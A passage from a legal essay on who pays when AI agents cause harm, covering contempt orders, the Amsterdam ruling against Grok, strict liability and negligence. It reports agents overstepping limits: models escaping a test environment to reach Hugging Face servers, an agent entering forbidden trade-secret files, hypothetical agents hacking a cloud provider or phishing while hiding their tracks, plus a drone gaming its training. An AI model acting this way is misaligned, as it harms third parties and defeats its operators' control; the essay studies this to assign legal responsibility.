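In all of these cases, the court addressed its order to people and left them to make the machine comply. *Remedies for Robots* (2019), by the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, argues that this is harder than it looks. The paper's "robots" include software that learns from data as well as physical machines. A judge who orders a person to keep away from a building can rely on that person to understand what the order is for. With a robot, somebody has to translate the order into code or a training goal, and the robot may then satisfy that code or goal while defeating the order's purpose.

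Lemley and Casey begin with a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, the engineers switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone's algorithm learned that, when it was far from the centre, the best way to get there was to fly out of the circle. The engineers had not programmed it to do this, and had not noticed that their own routine rewarded it.

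A court would have the same difficulty, and it would be further removed from the system. To get only the behaviour it wants, it would have to foresee the situations in which the order might apply and describe them very precisely. Lemley and Casey doubted that courts would do this well, since words convey intentions imperfectly and people predict the future badly. They also pointed out that people obey orders for reasons other than the size of the penalty, including shame and respect for the law. A system that treats a penalty only as a cost will break the order whenever the expected gain is larger.

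Part of this argument is out of date because current agents can read an order in plain English and often infer its purpose, so nobody has to translate every sentence into code. Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, was concerned about a lawyer who had answered questions at a hearing by reading from AI output, and she included a footnote in her opinion with instructions for any AI agent reading it. In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh notes that it is not clear whether such a footnote will affect any program's behaviour.

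His doubt seems right, as Brown's commands illustrate. "Stop working" is about as clear as an instruction can be, but Brown had difficulty making it take effect. Lemley and Casey worried mainly about how to say exactly what a machine must not do. That problem still matters when an order covers behaviour that a court cannot easily list in advance.

A court can avoid some of the drafting problem by banning the tool. The Capconvert order identified the forbidden agents by their history, so Brown only had to avoid using them and did not have to predict what they would do. The disadvantage is that such a ban is broad. An agent that had once worked with a Capconvert file would be off limits even for unrelated tasks such as booking a flight. Faegre Drinker suggests that lawyers in similar trade-secret cases consider asking for this kind of wording. It would become more attractive if Apple persuaded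 the Supreme Court to limit contempt to conduct that an order precisely describes.

### The Amsterdam order against Grok

The other approach is to ban an outcome and let the firm work out how to prevent it. The Amsterdam District Court did this on March 26, 2026, in a case about Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok was generating images at users' request and was not acting as an agent in this case. But like operators of agents, xAI and the companies behind the social network X were answerable for a system whose output they could not fully predict.

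In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted photographs with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, as PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) explains, so it is much less certain than its precision suggests. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, demanded on February 4 that the companies stop. It initially received no answer and applied for an urgent preliminary ruling 15 days later.

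The companies told the court that they shared Offlimits's aims and had already acted. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) records the safeguards they described:

- filters that rejected requests for sexual images of children
- tighter limits on images of real people in revealing clothing
- a rule that only paying subscribers could generate images through Grok's account on X

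They also said that guaranteeing 100% compliance was technically impossible. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not generate sexual images of children. It was also unclear why the January safeguards applied to Grok's website and to X but apparently not to the separate Grok app.

Offlimits tested the safeguards on March 9, three days before the hearing. It used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The companies' lawyers had just "categorically" denied that Grok allowed such images. According to PPC Land, the companies admitted that they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age because, they said, the law prohibited such tests. The judge concluded that they had not shown that their measures were effective.

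That conclusion matters to operators because the companies did have safeguards, more than Brown had. The judge wanted evidence that the safeguards worked, and a simple test by the other side was enough to raise serious doubt. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports the court's view that both X and xAI must prevent unlawful output even though users write the prompts.

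The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands who have not given explicit permission. It also banned xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while Grok violates the bans that apply to them. The companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and PPC Land reports that this maximum applies to each of the three companies separately. Offlimits (2026) regards the ban on undressing images as worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in the photographs live.

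The order's wording looks like a duty of result. The judge replied to the companies that they would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they claimed. Under the Benelux rules on penalty payments, however, they could later ask the court to cancel or reduce a penalty because it would be unreasonable to demand more effort. The companies might therefore be able to cite their efforts as an excuse after a breach, even though the order does not mention effort.

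The excuse would probably be weak, because the companies could switch the feature off. A perfect filter may be impossible, but the companies need one only if they keep the feature available. Operators can likewise obey most prohibitions on using an agent by switching it off. The wholesaler in the earlier example could obey a court order to keep out of the supplier's system by making its purchases by hand. An operator under such an order has a serious inability defence mainly when it can no longer stop the agent, or when stopping it would endanger something else the operator is obliged to protect, as in the Alabama prison case.

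### How far contempt cases apply to everyday conduct

These decisions do not apply directly to an operator that has received no order, because an order differs from a general duty of care in ways that make it fairer to expect more of the party bound by it.

A court order is specific, so Brown knew which company's information was off limits and which agents he could not use. Under a general duty of care, the wholesaler must act reasonably towards people whom its agent might harm, but the duty does not specify who they are, how the harm might happen or which precautions would be enough. Contempt law protects a party when there is fair doubt about whether an order covers its conduct, but negligence law has no equivalent protection. A firm can be liable for omitting a precaution that no rule mentioned.

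The party also knows about the order, usually because someone has served it with a copy, so it has a reason to check what its systems are doing. The wholesaler has to notice the danger for itself, while running a business in which many other things could go wrong. In negligence, foreseeability partly fills the role that knowledge has in contempt, but a foreseeable risk gives a firm less warning than a court order that names the firm.

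Finally, a party that finds a court order unclear or unworkable can ask the judge to change it, and the Supreme Court relied on that possibility when it refused to excuse the company in *McComb*. The wholesaler, by contrast, cannot get an advance ruling on whether its permissions are tight enough. Contempt also protects the authority of the courts, which would suffer if parties could ignore orders and apologise later. An ordinary claim for damages does not serve that purpose, so some of the severity of contempt law should not apply to it.

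The fact that reasonable diligence can excuse a party from contempt does not establish that it should be a complete defence in tort. Operators could argue that if diligence can excuse a party that disobeyed a judge's specific order, it should also excuse a firm that was under no order. But a party that escapes contempt avoids only a particular set of sanctions, and the person it harmed may still have an ordinary claim against it. Some ordinary claims, such as those under *Rylands v Fletcher*, never depended on carelessness.

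An American court usually requires clear and convincing evidence of a breach before it finds contempt, partly because the sanctions can be severe. A supplier suing an operator for its losses has to meet only the ordinary civil standard of proof. Lawyers who apply the diligence test from contempt cases to such a suit without accounting for this difference will understate the operator's risk of liability.

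### Whether a known tendency counts as notice

The wholesaler's best argument is that nobody warned it. One reply is that agents are now known to exceed their instructions, so anyone who uses one has been warned. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models broke out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's reports on Claude describe similar behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, the lawyer Matt Nealon advised companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limitations. His *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* also describes court guidance on liability as uncertain.

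On this view, agents' known tendency to disobey instructions puts the operator on notice, much as a court order does for a party in contempt. The wholesaler could not say it was unforeseeable that an agent would enter a restricted system after being told not to. It should have planned for the possibility that the instruction might fail.

I would not put much weight on this kind of general notice by itself.

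The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, and a wholesaler can learn little from a report that some models have broken out of a test environment about how often its own agent will ignore a rule while ordering stock. General notice of such incidents can justify general precautions, such as withholding passwords that the agent does not need, but it is weaker evidence that the wholesaler should have anticipated a particular failure.

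Notice from the operator's own agent is much stronger, and the Capconvert record may contain an example. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, discusses the preliminary injunction that followed the restraining order in May. The record included an apparent prompt to an agent about its "most important rule", which said "You violated it on February 26th, 2026, and it nearly destroyed Ben's career". Its stated purpose was to make clear to any agent working with Brown that it must not access Capconvert's files. Another bot reportedly disputed that the access had happened, and Tushnet expects that finding the truth will take many expensive hours of lawyers' time.

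If the prompt is accurate, it is awkward evidence for an operator because it shows both that Brown cared about the rule and that he believed an agent had already broken it. Repeating the instruction more emphatically is a poor precaution at that point, because the operator has reason to think such instructions do not reliably work. If the prompt is wrong about the earlier access, it still shows what Brown believed when he wrote it.

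A complaint from the injured party can come even closer to an order. Suppose the supplier writes to the wholesaler on Monday that the agent entered the supplier's restricted system, and attaches the access records. The wholesaler now knows which agent, system and kind of entry are at issue, although no judge has ruled. If the agent enters again on Thursday, the wholesaler can hardly argue that its general duties were too vague, and a court could reasonably ask what it did between the two dates. Offlimits gave the companies behind Grok a similar warning in its letter of February 4, seven weeks before the court ruled.

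Operators can fairly object that if public reports about agents put everyone on notice of every kind of misbehaviour, then every failure was foreseeable and the duty of care starts to resemble a duty of result. But foreseeability is only one element of negligence. The supplier would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that the wholesaler failed to take, and a wholesaler that had restricted the agent's access in response to the known risk would have an answer to the claim.

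Basing liability on notice can penalise operators who look for violations. A firm that records its agent's violations creates evidence of what it knew, while a firm that never reads the logs can claim it did not know. Negligence law limits this advantage by holding firms to what a reasonable firm would have known, so ignoring the logs is not safe. Firms may still be tempted to ignore them where the injured party has to prove what the logs would have shown.

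## The case for answering for the result, whatever the care taken

Supporters of strict liability, which would make operators liable for whatever their agents did, argue that the operator chose to hand the work to an agent and gains from doing so. The operator is also better able than a stranger harmed by the agent to prevent the loss or insure against it, and the stranger may be unable to prove what went wrong inside the model. A weaker argument is that operators would have less reason to avoid reading the logs, because their liability would not depend on what they knew.

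### Why the person in control should pay

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes the version of this case that best fits operators. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) treats AI systems as instruments that people use for their own benefit. When one causes damage, Lior argues, the law should hold liable the human "principal", meaning the person or firm in control. Lior borrows an illustration from another legal scholar, Jack Balkin. In Jewish legend, a rabbi brings a clay figure, the golem, to life to do his bidding. If the golem hurts someone, the rabbi is liable, because the golem has nothing to pay with.

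The reasons are mostly practical. Lior argues that the principal is best placed to prevent accidents, to insure against them and to decide how much to use the agent. The wholesaler could have withheld passwords, bought insurance or kept ordering by hand. The supplier can also take some precautions, since it runs the restricted system and has to secure it, so Lior's claim that victims can do nothing to protect themselves is too strong here. IMDA's group discussed whether firms whose systems agents visit should take specific precautions, such as the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But the supplier cannot change the agent's permissions or switch it off.

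Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that when the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts in a negligence case ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. A court hearing the supplier's negligence claim would probably examine the wholesaler's permissions and monitoring in much the same way, without asking whether a small firm needed an agent to order its stock. Under strict liability the wholesaler would have to consider that question itself, because it would pay for the accidents that careful use does not prevent.

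Weil puts particular weight on harm to third parties. A customer harmed by an AI product can put pressure on the seller by demanding compensation or going to a competitor, but a stranger has no such leverage. The wholesaler's supplier has a little, because it could stop selling to the wholesaler, but a firm that had never dealt with the wholesaler would have none.

Fault can also be hard to prove. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an interview for an insurance magazine, Lior describes this as a problem of "many hands". The fault might lie with whoever wrote the prompt, trained the model or distributed it, and the model's opacity makes it hard to tell which. Even a claimant with full access to the developer's records could struggle to prove fault because, as IMDA notes, nobody can say definitively how much training data is enough.

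This argument is stronger against developers than against operators. A court can order the wholesaler to hand over its instructions and permissions, which are ordinary business records that an expert can read. The supplier is in difficulty when those records show nothing wrong, because the cause then probably lies inside the model. In that case, nobody at the wholesaler was careless, so the supplier would recover from the wholesaler only under strict liability.

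Some members of IMDA's group liked strict liability because victims would not have to argue over who was at fault. The supplier could claim from any of a defined group of firms, such as the developer and the operator, and those firms would then split the compensation among themselves. Since that could take years, the law might name one firm to pay first and recover from the others later. The group suggested choosing either the firm closest to the harm, here the wholesaler, or the firm most able to pay, here the developer.

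Weil and Lior differ on who should pay when the operator was careful. Weil says "the buck should stop with the model developer", and helped design Rhode Island's proposed Senate Bill 358 for cases like this one. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not prevent or notice the scheme. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the model's developer if neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

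The wholesaler might therefore pay nothing under Weil's bill. His work supports the view that someone should compensate the supplier even without proof of carelessness, but the case for making the wholesaler pay depends on Lior's argument about control.

### An employer's liability for its employees

Lior's preferred legal model is *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rule's limits. It does not cover independent contractors, whose methods the employer has no right to control, or employees who depart too far from the job. The employer is still liable if a delivery driver crashes on a "detour", such as going a few streets out of the way to buy lunch, but not on a "frolic", such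 as taking the van to the coast for the weekend.

The wholesaler's agent looks more like the driver buying lunch. It was working on an order and presumably entered the restricted system to complete it. Weil and colleagues think an agent probably stays within its "scope of deployment", their equivalent of an employee's job, when it pursues its assigned goal using means its principal would disapprove of. On that view, the wholesaler's explicit prohibition would be no defence, much as management's ban did not save the English concrete company from being held in contempt.

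The answer changes if the agent was pursuing some other goal. IMDA mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Weil and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the wholesaler would not be liable if its agent had broken into the supplier's system to do the same.

Employers are generally not liable for an employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left the job to pursue their own ends, but applying that exception to agents would produce odd results. An employee on a frolic is still personally liable, so the victim can sue them, even if they have little money, whereas nobody can sue an agent. The victim would therefore lose their claim in exactly the cases where the agent had strayed furthest from its instructions, and the operator of a badly misbehaving agent would be better off than the operator of a mildly disobedient one. A legislature that borrowed the employer's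 rule for agents would have good reason to narrow this exception or drop it.

Another, more basic obstacle for courts is that an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and Weil and colleagues knew of no court that had held an AI agent or any other software liable for one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats programs as instruments of their users. Weil and colleagues report Lior's reply that the programs the Restatement's drafters had in mind were not comparable to today's advanced agents.

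The Rhode Island bill offers a way to avoid the problem without making the agent a legal person. A court would ask whether the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. If the tort requires a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, the court would presume that the agent had the one a jury would infer in a human who acted the same way, and the defendant could try to rebut that presumption. The wholesaler's case would be fairly easy to decide under this test, because a human buyer who knowingly entered a supplier's restricted system would almost certainly have committed a wrong.

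The law makes employers pay for harm their staff cause partly because employers can watch their staff and enforce rules. Weil and colleagues doubt that this reasoning applies to agents that people can control only to a limited degree. If the real concern is that using an agent creates a risk nobody can fully manage, they think the law on dangerous activities fits better.

### Tigers and dogs

The owner of a tiger is liable if it escapes and bites someone, whatever precautions the owner took. Lior used this comparison in the interview with Douglas, and Weil uses it in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay arguing that the companies building the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it does. American law imposes the same strict liability on people who keep other animals known to be dangerous. This includes a dog whose owner knows it is vicious, but usually not one that has never hurt anyone.

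The wholesaler's liability depends on which animal the agent resembles. If the agent is treated like a tiger, the wholesaler is liable for the first break-in, but if it is treated like a dog, the supplier must show that the wholesaler knew the agent was prone to this kind of behaviour. In the earlier example, the supplier complained on Monday about one entry and the agent got in again on Thursday. In a negligence case, the wholesaler could defend itself by showing that it had tightened the agent's permissions on Tuesday. It could not use that defence under the rule for animals with known tendencies, because an owner who knows of the tendency is liable even if they took care.

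An agent that orders stock seems more like the dog, since most such agents presumably do their work without hurting anyone. One difference helps the supplier. Copies of the same model share the same training, so the wholesaler can learn more from an incident at another firm using that model for similar work than a dog owner can learn from a neighbour's dog. It still cannot learn everything, because the other firm may have given its agent quite different instructions and permissions.

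Lior's article argued that comparisons such as the one between AI agents and animals all lead back to the relationship between a principal and an agent, because an animal's keeper is simply the human in control. The article did not itself rely on the animal comparison.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite is liable for injuries from the debris even if it did everything properly. Courts apply the same rule to some other activities, including hazardous waste disposal and crop dusting with poisons. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of the most powerful AI systems this way, because nobody fully understands them and the industry's best practices "may simply not be good enough".

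American courts use two main versions of the test, both of which Weil and colleagues reproduce. Under the newer one, in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The older Restatement (Second) lists six factors:

- how high the risk is
- how great the harm is likely to be
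- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The wholesaler would probably escape liability under both versions, because an agent that places orders does not obviously create a highly significant risk of physical harm. The supplier's $2 million loss may also not be covered. The older version covers harm to people, land and movable property, which might include wrecked servers, but the sales the supplier lost while its system was down look purely financial.

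The requirement that the activity be uncommon is also getting harder to meet. Weil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developing and deploying agents was clearly not yet common. By May 2026, IMDA listed coding assistants, customer service agents and personalised retail assistants among the agents businesses were using. The community-value factor would also favour operators, who could point to the time and money agents save. Weil and colleagues expected most courts to refuse to extend the doctrine to agents unless a major event pushed them to, but warned firms not to rule that out.

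Where the rule applies, it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If courts classed agents as dangerous because they might break into other people's systems, the wholesaler would be strictly liable for the break-in but not for an order the agent sent to the wrong address.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The ban applies to operators as well as developers, because operators use AI. It is not strict liability, though people could easily mistake it for that.

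Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the then-pending bill, found no example of a defendant succeeding with it. It described an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

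AB 316 removes an excuse but does not reduce what the claimant has to prove, so it does not make liability strict. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the original wording as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

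The law's supporters had a modest aim. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, argues that users of AI should be "equally responsible or not responsible" as users of any other machine. It compares them to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. That owner is liable for being negligent, unlike Lior's tiger owner, who is liable however careful they were.

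If the wholesaler is in California, it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the break-in, that tighter permissions would not have prevented it, or that the developer or the supplier was partly to blame. If the supplier sues for negligence, a wholesaler that took reasonable care should win.

Courts may have trouble separating the argument that AB 316 bans from the ones it allows. An operator that says nobody could have predicted the agent's choice is offering evidence about foreseeability, which is allowed, but is also in effect making the banned argument that the agent acted on its own. The ban probably matters most when a defendant argues that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does.

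### The objections and how supporters answer them

IMDA's group disagreed on whether strict liability suits agents. One concern was that it treats a firm that invests in testing and safeguards the same as one that doesn't, which could discourage the investment. But it treats the two firms the same only after an accident. The careful firm's agent should cause fewer accidents, so the firm should pay damages less often.

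This reply works better for a large operator than for a small one. A company running thousands of agents will see its precautions reflected in its costs. A wholesaler with one agent might be careless for years without an accident, or be careful and still face a ruinous claim. Insurance could reduce the role of luck if insurers can tell which firms are careful and charge them less.

Some members of the group gave a different answer, which does not depend on the numbers. They argued that even a responsible operator chose to use an agent knowing that agents are unpredictable, so its care should not by itself absolve it. Their argument has some force against the wholesaler, which could have ordered by hand, and the supplier has lost the same $2 million however careful the wholesaler was.

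IMDA also raised moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. It was concerned that end users might use agents less responsibly if liability moved up to the firms that supply them. If the wholesaler is liable, the worry is more that the supplier might neglect its own security because it expects compensation. Courts could deal with much of that by reducing the award when the claimant was careless.

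A more serious objection is that an operator's liability has no obvious limit. In a fictional case in IMDA's paper, Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The document holding her details is unavailable because the cloud provider is doing maintenance, so the agent hacks the provider's servers to get it. The provider suffers more downtime, other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. If Alice were strictly liable for all of this harm, she could go bankrupt.

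The group suggested several ways to narrow the rule. The law could cap the amount of liability, cover only high-risk uses or cover only dealings between businesses and consumers. It could also limit liability by proximity, using what the paper calls "one-hop" and "two-hop" losses. A one-hop limit would presumably make Alice pay the cloud provider but not the victims of identity theft.

These limits make the risk easier to insure, but each leaves somebody without a strict-liability claim. A rule for high-risk uses might not cover the wholesaler's purchasing agent, and a rule for consumer dealings would not. At least for the most advanced AI, Weil rejects a cap on liability like the one American law sets for nuclear power plants. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is meant only to compensate victims, but not if it is also meant to make companies take the risk of a catastrophe seriously.

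The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would impose strict liability only for the largest harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and only on developers of the most powerful models. Like AB 316, the bill would bar the excuse that the AI "acted on its own". But it would exempt deployers, partly because small firms have little ability to test or fix the model they use. The supplier would still have to rely on existing law against the wholesaler.

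Critics also worry that open-ended liability would discourage useful work. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will have strong reasons to invest even after paying for the harm it causes. This assumes that a company collects most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for the developers of general-purpose models partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people. Some operators could also produce benefits that go mostly to others. A charity that uses an agent to find housing for homeless families, for example, would pay for all the agent's accidents and keep almost none of the gain.

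The remaining objection is that agents are not dangerous enough for strict liability. Members of IMDA's group pointed out that lawmakers and courts have traditionally reserved it for inherently dangerous activities. Singapore's courts have applied the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* to hot works, such as welding, so the category extends beyond wild animals and explosives. Including an agent that orders stock would still be hard to justify.

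But this objection applies to only some of the legal models. An employer is liable for a filing clerk as well as for a demolition crew, without anyone having to show that filing is dangerous. Makers of defective products are in a similar position, including makers of AI systems under the EU's new product liability rules. A supporter of operator liability can concede that agents are not dangerous in the way tigers are and rely on the employer's rule instead, although courts or legislatures would still have to extend that rule to software.

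Lior told Douglas that strict liability is "not popular right now", and expects the law to move to negligence once AI has safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags. The interview compares the present to the early years of motoring, before cars had either. On this view, the case for strict liability depends less on how dangerous agents are than on how little anyone yet knows about using them safely. That case would probably stop applying sooner to routine purchasing than to newer and riskier uses.

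## The case for owing reasonable diligence and no more

Supporters of a duty of effort think the law should apply a negligence standard from the start, instead of adopting one later as Lior expects. On their view, the wholesaler owes the supplier reasonable diligence, and the supplier bears the $2 million loss unless it can show a lapse by the wholesaler.

Neither the supplier nor a careful wholesaler did anything wrong, so although this looks harsh on the supplier, moving the loss to the wholesaler would add legal fees without making the loss any smaller. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that the state should leave an accidental loss where it falls unless moving it brings some clear benefit. Making a careless operator pay gives other operators a reason to take care, but making a careful one pay mostly turns it into the supplier's insurer, and the supplier could have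 bought insurance itself.

### Rewarding care

Under negligence, an operator that takes the required care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has a strong incentive to take that care. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses this kind of economic reasoning to argue that operators should not face strict liability, which he considers too inflexible for them. He argues that their duty should instead grow with what they know. For example, the wholesaler would owe more care if the developer had warned it that the model sometimes ignores access rules. In simple cases, where the operator has all the relevant information, Herbosch thinks the duty may still come close to strict liability.

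Herbosch only partly supports the lenient position. He also argues that a victim who never chose to deal with an AI system cannot avoid the harm by behaving differently, and concludes that strict liability is needed to give developers and operators the right incentives. A page later he exempts operators from strict liability, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. He may mean that developers should be strictly liable while operators face a more flexible standard, but he wants victims to have a claim against both.

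He also accepts that negligence may not stop a firm from using a risky tool too much, which was Weil's complaint about the SUV driver. English lawyers have a partial answer. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) says a court will often need to examine, among other things, whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A judge could therefore ask why the wholesaler did not order its stock by hand, though this would probably count only against an operator whose agent was plainly unsuited to the job.

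Ramakrishnan defends negligence on doctrinal grounds. The same model can write software, answer customers and carry out plans of its own, and a general duty of care can cover all these uses more easily than rules written for products or employees. He is writing about developers, but his reasoning also applies to an operator that gives one agent many kinds of work.

Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law in two ways. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, so the supplier might recover little even if it proved that the wholesaler was careless. He would therefore extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. He would also add a "malfunction" rule, which would let a claimant go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an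 intentional tort. Breaking into a restricted system would probably qualify. The jury could still side with the defendant, but by proposing this rule, Ramakrishnan concedes that carelessness may be too hard to prove, even though he supports negligence.

### The English lawyers' statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers, concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, mainly through contract and negligence. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* does not bind courts, but a Pinsent Masons lawyer quoted in the firm's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential.

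The panel's position is close to a duty of effort. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Where nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the statement as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The panel also rejected the comparison with employees that Lior prefers, reasoning that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does because the system is not a legal person.

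The panel also thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI caused by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields places this remark in a discussion of causation. A knife manufacturer usually escapes liability for a stabbing because the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury. The panel was asking whether an agent's decision does the same for its operator, and mostly thought it does not. Taken on its own, the remark could make the wholesaler liable however careful it was, but if it is only about causation, the supplier would still have to show that the wholesaler had been careless.

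English law does impose stricter duties in some relationships. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the panel's example of a hospital trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient even if it had taken all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The supplier has no comparable relationship with the wholesaler.

### Weighing precautions

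To decide what care an operator owed, an American judge might begin with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

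B < P × L

He concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a more accurate test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing the $2 million break-in, an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Removing passwords the agent does not need costs $1,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000. That prevents $3,000 of expected loss, so the wholesaler should do it. Having an employee approve every step costs another $40,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000. That prevents only $800 more, so a wholesaler that skipped it would not be negligent. The supplier would bear the remaining expected loss of $1,000 a year.

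These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. If the original risk were ten times smaller, even removing the passwords would fail the test. Approving every step would be worth its cost only if the risk were more than 50 times greater. Hand admitted in a 1949 case that the factors in his formula mostly could not be measured. The formula still helps to organise an argument, because a claimant who uses it will look for a cheap precaution that the operator missed.

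Herbosch thinks an operator may be negligent even if its agent makes fewer mistakes than a person would. For example, a doctor who uses an AI agent that outperforms human doctors may still be negligent if the agent is outdated and a better one was reasonably available. But he accepts that checking every output by hand would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

### What other operators do

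The wholesaler might point out that most small firms set up their agents the same way. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because their crews, without working radios, missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find it careless.

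This matters for agents because firms have adopted them faster than they have learned to supervise them. If hardly any wholesalers restrict what their agents can read, a judge may conclude that nearly all wholesalers are careless.

Common practice gives professionals more protection. In England, the usual test is whether a professional acted as a reasonable body of the profession would have. A&O Shearman reports that the panel thought several lapses were likely to be negligent, including failing to investigate a new or untested system and failing to oversee its output. The panel also thought a professional might sometimes be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist didn't use a tool that would have found a cancer.

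Requiring oversight is awkward for agents, since people use them partly to avoid watching every step. IMDA's group raised this problem about Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud provider while she slept. Watching it constantly could be a large burden, and the group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". That standard seems fair for a consumer using a product sold to the general public. It should probably protect the wholesaler less, because a business that gives software the power to spend money and log in to other firms' systems can be expected to ask for advice. The judge in *Capconvert* told Brown much the same.

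### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement fare, shows how a tribunal can apply negligence law to an automated system. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. The British Columbia tribunal held that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

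Supporters of a duty of effort can cite the case as proof that ordinary negligence law works, because a passenger won a small claim against a large airline without a new statute or an expert on language models.

But the tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, how often it gave wrong answers or what a better one would have cost. The airline had provided no information about the chatbot's nature, so there was little to examine. In effect, the wrong answer was enough to establish carelessness, so the ruling seems closer to imposing a duty of result than its wording suggests. The ruling is also weak authority, because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information to the airline's own customer. The supplier would need to show what the wholesaler should have done differently.

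### What the operator must foresee

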